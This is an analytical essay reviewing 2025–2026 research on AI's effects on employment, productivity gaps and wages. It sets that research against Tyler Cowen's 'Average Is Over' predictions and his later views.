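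In the latest revision of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, up from 15 percent a year earlier. That gap combines a fall of about 11 percent in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations with growth of about 10 percent in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

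Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and this affected employment more than base pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is close to Cowen's division between workers whom machines replace and workers whom machines make more valuable, but outcomes also differed by age within the same occupation. Employment fell among young software developers and rose among older ones, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, and worse at what people learn through practice.

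AI's contribution to the gap is still uncertain. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of it opened before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so the earlier losses probably had other causes. The dashboard's sample also leaves out new firms, where young people might be finding work.

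*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found a similar pattern in job postings. The study measured each public company's exposure to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, by how closely the company's share price moved with weekly agent use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed than average went on to have 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, the difference was 4.7 percent. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and postings don't directly measure employment, but this evidence comes from quite different data and also suggests that the effect falls mainly on junior workers.

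Studies of the whole labor market have found little effect from AI. In 2025, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found that the mix of occupations had been generally stable since November 2022. A Yale analysis in October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not searching did not change the result.

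These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the Stanford sample, so even if all of them worked in exposed occupations, an 11 percent fall would remove less than 1 percent of jobs. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a hospital instead does not count as unemployed. A study of whole occupations will also miss a firm that keeps its experienced staff and stops hiring beginners.

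Official figures put the fall in full-time office and administrative support employment at 522,000 over the twelve years to the third quarter of 2025, and at another 418,000 over the next year. The recent drop may be an early sign of something broader, but one year's change in a survey can mislead, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its population estimates every January. It would take another year or two of such losses to show that AI had sped up the decline Cowen predicted.

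## Do people who work well with AI gain most, and what does Cowen say now?

Cowen expected people who work well with intelligent machines to pull ahead of those who don't. The best-known study of AI in a workplace, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found something close to the opposite. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore.

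The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had it with those who did not, adjusting for each agent's usual performance and time in the job. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The weakest fifth resolved 36 percent more, while the strongest fifth showed no significant gain and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

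The assistant's developer gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training it, so other agents probably picked up their habits from it. Even when the software failed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although such failures were rare and the estimates are noisy.

Agents who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained about 25 percent, against 10 percent for those who followed them least. The closest followers seem to have gained by working well with the machine, but following suggestions is a different skill from the one Cowen admired in chess, where good operators knew when to doubt an engine. The strongest agents followed more suggestions over time, even though their chats got slightly worse.

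Several other early experiments had similar results. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, collected four of them and contrasted them with the older consensus that "Average Is Over". In one, ChatGPT roughly halved the initial differences between professionals on writing tasks. In another, GPT-4 greatly improved the exam results of the weakest law students and lowered those of the best. Smith argues that older software rewarded people who could think like a computer, while generative AI does much of that thinking for them. His explanation uses Cowen's own argument about scarcity but reaches a different result, because an ability is no longer scarce when a cheap program supplies it to everyone.

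The same can happen between people with different amounts of schooling. Gálvez, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant. The assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between the more and less educated. In a follow-up task without AI, the less educated kept part of their gain, but a sizable gap returned.

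### Skill with AI as a separate ability

These experiments mostly rank people by education or by how well they did the work without AI. Cowen's forecast is about skill at working with machines, which may be different. The winners of the 2005 Freestyle tournament, for example, were chess players of modest strength who knew a lot about chess engines.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to separate the two. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the other group 48 percent. Skill at using AI predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not.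 By this skill, Anand and Idan mean the ability to write clear prompts, check the answers and refine them. Beginners gained more than advanced students only if they had it.

This is the most direct support for Cowen among these experiments, but it is weak. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so those who finished may not have been comparable. The paper also describes the measure of skill with AI inconsistently, listing it among students' self-assessments in one place and as inferred from their behaviour in another. If the measure was partly a self-rating, it may also have captured confidence or enthusiasm.

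A lack of this skill may also be fairly easy to make up for. Beginners who received a one-off outline of the topics to study scored 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for those who had only ChatGPT, and their scores varied less. The outline seemed to help the least skilled users most, although these differences were only weakly significant. If a page of guidance can replace much of the skill, employers won't pay a large premium for it for long.

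*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes two more exceptions to the pattern of weaker people gaining most. In a Kenyan trial, AI business advice did not help the worst-performing small firms. In a college debating competition, an AI tool made weaker debaters' arguments clearer, while it improved stronger debaters' credibility and rebuttals.

Experiments of this kind limit what a very skilled user can do, because everyone gets the same short task. Jarred Sumner had no such limit when he worked on Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering",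 with trial runs and reviews in which AI agents looked for faults in the work.

Sumner fits Cowen's picture of the highly productive operator, but he had also started Bun in 2021 and knew it very well. We can't tell from his case how much of the result came from his skill with AI, his knowledge of the program or Claude. He also worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and used a version of Claude that was not yet on sale. High output also doesn't guarantee high pay. If the next version of Claude lets an ordinary programmer do what Sumner did in July 2026, the price of such work will fall.

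### From output to pay

None of these studies measured how much skill with AI adds to a person's wage. People who list AI skills on their CVs often have other scarce skills too, so comparing their pay with other people's would not isolate the effect of the AI skills.

Higher output per worker can reduce the demand for workers. If support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 13 percent fewer hours of work (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). It might instead hire more beginners, now that they learn faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring and leave both possibilities open.

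Guy Lichtinger, an economist who studies AI and hiring, points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that people in different jobs do different tasks, so an experiment in which everyone does the same task can't detect a widening gap between occupations. For example, if AI raised a junior analyst's pay from $80,000 to $110,000 and a senior analyst's from $120,000 to $130,000, the gap between them would shrink from $40,000 to $20,000. But if a cleaner's pay stayed at $40,000, the analysts' average pay would rise from two and a half times the cleaner's to three times.

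The same problem arises within a profession. A first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner looks after clients, and AI is better at drafting memos than at looking after clients. If both write a memo with AI in an experiment, the beginner will gain more, but the firm may decide that it no longer needs a beginner. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found in 2025 that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. That matches the payroll evidence on young workers.

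GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* gives two reasons why high earners might come out ahead. In the near term, AI may help more with the work high earners do. Later, if it takes over whole tasks, more of the income may go to the owners of the software and machines and less to workers. That shift would not depend on anyone's skill with AI, so it could produce a rich minority quite unlike the one Cowen described.

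#### Why AI could narrow the wage gap

AI can also let people into jobs that used to be too hard for them. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built a model of the labor market around this effect, which they call simplification. A worker's output on a task is

y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r)

where ℓ is the time spent on the task, γ is how productive people are at it in general, h is the worker's skill and r is the skill that the task requires. The function f measures how well the worker's skill matches the requirement. AI can raise γ, which helps everyone in proportion. It can automate the task, so that the worker's time goes to other tasks. Or it can lower r, which mainly helps people who fell short before.

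The table shows the difference with invented numbers and a simpler matching rule than the model's. Under this rule, a worker with enough skill produces 1 unit, and one with half the required skill produces half a unit.

| | Worker with skill 8 | Worker with skill 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (task requires 8) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| AI doubles everyone's productivity | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
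| AI lowers the requirement to 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Althoff and Reichardt estimated workers' skills and wages from a long-running American survey and used language models to rate how AI could affect each task. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average pay grows by 28 percent, while the 90/10 ratio drops by 24 percent. Clerical work shrinks, as Cowen forecast, but construction and manufacturing become more important. Verbal skills lose the most value. The jobs that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, because more people become able to do them.

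Those figures assume that everyone adopts AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when the model includes the cost of adoption, the 90/10 ratio falls by 15 percent and average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. Cowen would then be roughly right that pay stagnates but wrong that workers split into two groups.

These results come from simulations and depend heavily on how much AI lowers skill requirements. Althoff and Reichardt justify that effect partly with the experiments in which weaker workers gained most, so the model is not independent evidence for it. A 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen shares with Alex Tabarrok, called the paper "new and optimistic" (*AI, labor markets, and wages*).

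#### Why the gap could widen again

Agrawal and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the AI experiments with the history of computers, which increased inequality. They separate skill at carrying out a task from judgment, which includes spotting what is worth doing next. In the simplest version of their model, a worker improves a product step by step. At each step the worker spots another possible improvement with probability γ (a different γ from the one above), and the work ends the first time this fails. If each improvement is worth M, the expected value of the work is

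V = γM / (1 − γ)

A worker with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a worker with γ = 0.8 makes four. If a better tool doubles M from 1 to 2, the value of the first worker's work rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 4 to 8, so the gap doubles from 3 to 6. The tool also makes differences in skill at carrying out the work matter less. Agrawal and colleagues therefore think AI may first narrow inequality, by doing what skilled people used to do, and later widen it, by making good judgment more valuable. The record for computers may already reflect the later stage.

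This would still bear out Cowen's forecast, since knowing what to ask is the kind of judgment he valued. But the model doesn't predict when the turn will come, so for now it fits narrowing and widening equally well. It also assumes that people keep an advantage in judgment. Agrawal and colleagues argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because a person can adapt to an unexpected situation while an automated system must follow judgments fixed in advance. In chess, though, engines' judgment improved along with their calculation until the human partner had almost nothing to add.

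It is too early to judge whether people who work well with AI will be paid much more than others. The experiments show large gains for weak performers on shared tasks, and the best evidence that skill with AI matters comes from a small study of students.

### Cowen's own list of predictions

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Cowen listed fifteen of the book's main predictions in Marginal Revolution's *Predictions from Average is Over*. He wrote that "not all of those predictions have come true" but did not name any that had failed. The second prediction is that labor market returns will go to people who are able and willing to work with AI. The list omits the thinning middle and stagnant wages, which were also part of the book's central forecast.

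The first item, a major breakthrough in the power and generality of AI "within a foreseeable time period", has come true. By 2026 AI could write most kinds of software and prove new theorems. But the prediction sets no deadline, and Cowen chose this wording after the breakthrough had begun. In a 2026 interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he said AI had arrived "maybe five years sooner" than he expected when he wrote the book. He said he changed his mind when he got early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so he had presumably expected something like it around 2028.

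Cowen also predicts in the list that machines will soon be "effective producers of science" by methods that people can't follow. He had been more cautious a month earlier in *Tyler Cowen AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session. Asked whether GPT models made up more than a tenth of the progress needed to automate most scientific research, he replied that they were "not close to ten percent even" and that people would remain paramount in research.

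The prediction on the list has held up better than that answer. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before it.

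People can trust such a proof without understanding how the model found it, as long as someone confirms that the code states the intended theorem. Cowen's claim was about how machines arrive at their results, so checkable proofs don't refute it. They do count against another prediction on the list, that more and more outputs will be "so smart we will not be able to evaluate them". For roughly 325 of the papers, a computer can do most of the evaluation. The other 400 or so still need expert readers, or a later translation into code.

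The evidence from economics is also mixed. It supports Cowen's prediction that machines would produce science, but only partly supports his prediction that their methods would be illegible. In his monograph *The Marginal Revolution* (2026), Cowen describes a study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how defendants' faces affect judges' decisions. Using only the mugshot, their program could account for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. Cowen calls the workings of such programs "far from transparent", but the researchers extracted two features that anyone can understand: whether the defendant looked well-groomed and whether the face was heavy-set.

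The evidence also partly supports another prediction on the list, free or nearly free online education. In Anand and Idan's experiment, students with only the free version of ChatGPT did better than students who could consult textbooks, videos and other people. But the researchers paid these university students to take part, whereas Cowen had hoped that free teaching would give poorer people a way into the top group. The prediction is also hard to disprove because the list doesn't specify how many people will want to learn this way. In the Sana interview, Cowen complained that American universities still treated AI mainly as a way for students to cheat.

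### What Cowen expects now

Cowen told an audience in New York in 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" but would change most jobs. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he thought elite lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners were most at risk. He expected the winners to be those who take the initiative and work out how to use AI agents, including immigrants and people in poorer countries.

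He was more specific in the Sana interview, where he said that someone who now earns $2 million a year in Manhattan might end up earning $350,000 at an energy company in Houston. He expected there to be many more billionaires, and he expected the poor to be much better off because they would have cheap or free access to intelligence. He also expected AI to create work for people. For example, AI would generate more biological ideas than anyone could test by simulation, so laboratories might need millions of workers, most of them without PhDs, to run experiments.

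Cowen expects AI to raise American growth from about 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent. He points out that information technology added about half a point in the late 1990s, and he argues that however capable AI becomes, the speed at which people and institutions adopt it will limit the gain. He estimates that slow-moving sectors, including government, universities and much of health care, make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy. An extra half point a year would make the economy about 16 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be (1.025³⁰/1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.16).

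Much of this extends the book's argument that machines raise the value of whatever they can't supply, and that people who can direct them do best. In the 2023 question-and-answer session, Cowen wrote that "the skill of the operator will remain paramount" and referred readers to the book. He added that the people with this skill were probably very different from those who had succeeded until then. He guessed that AI would greatly improve the work of about five percent of people in the short and medium run, a smaller group than the 10 to 15 percent in the book.

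His view of who loses has changed more. In 2013 he expected machines to take over moderately difficult office work and employers to prize reliable people. By 2026 he thought the likely losers were well-paid professionals who "work hard" and have "more or less always done what they've been told". He also considered unskilled labor plentiful in 2013, which is hard to reconcile with millions of new jobs for people without advanced degrees. If these forecasts are right, AI will narrow the gap between ordinary workers and much of the professional class, while a few people at the very top grow far richer.

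Cowen did not present any of this as a correction. In the Sana interview he described the book as "more or less predicting the AI revolution", and the only mistake he mentioned was that AI had come sooner than he expected. The wage split he predicted should then have come early too, but he did not discuss why low-paid workers' wages had risen faster than high earners' since 2013.
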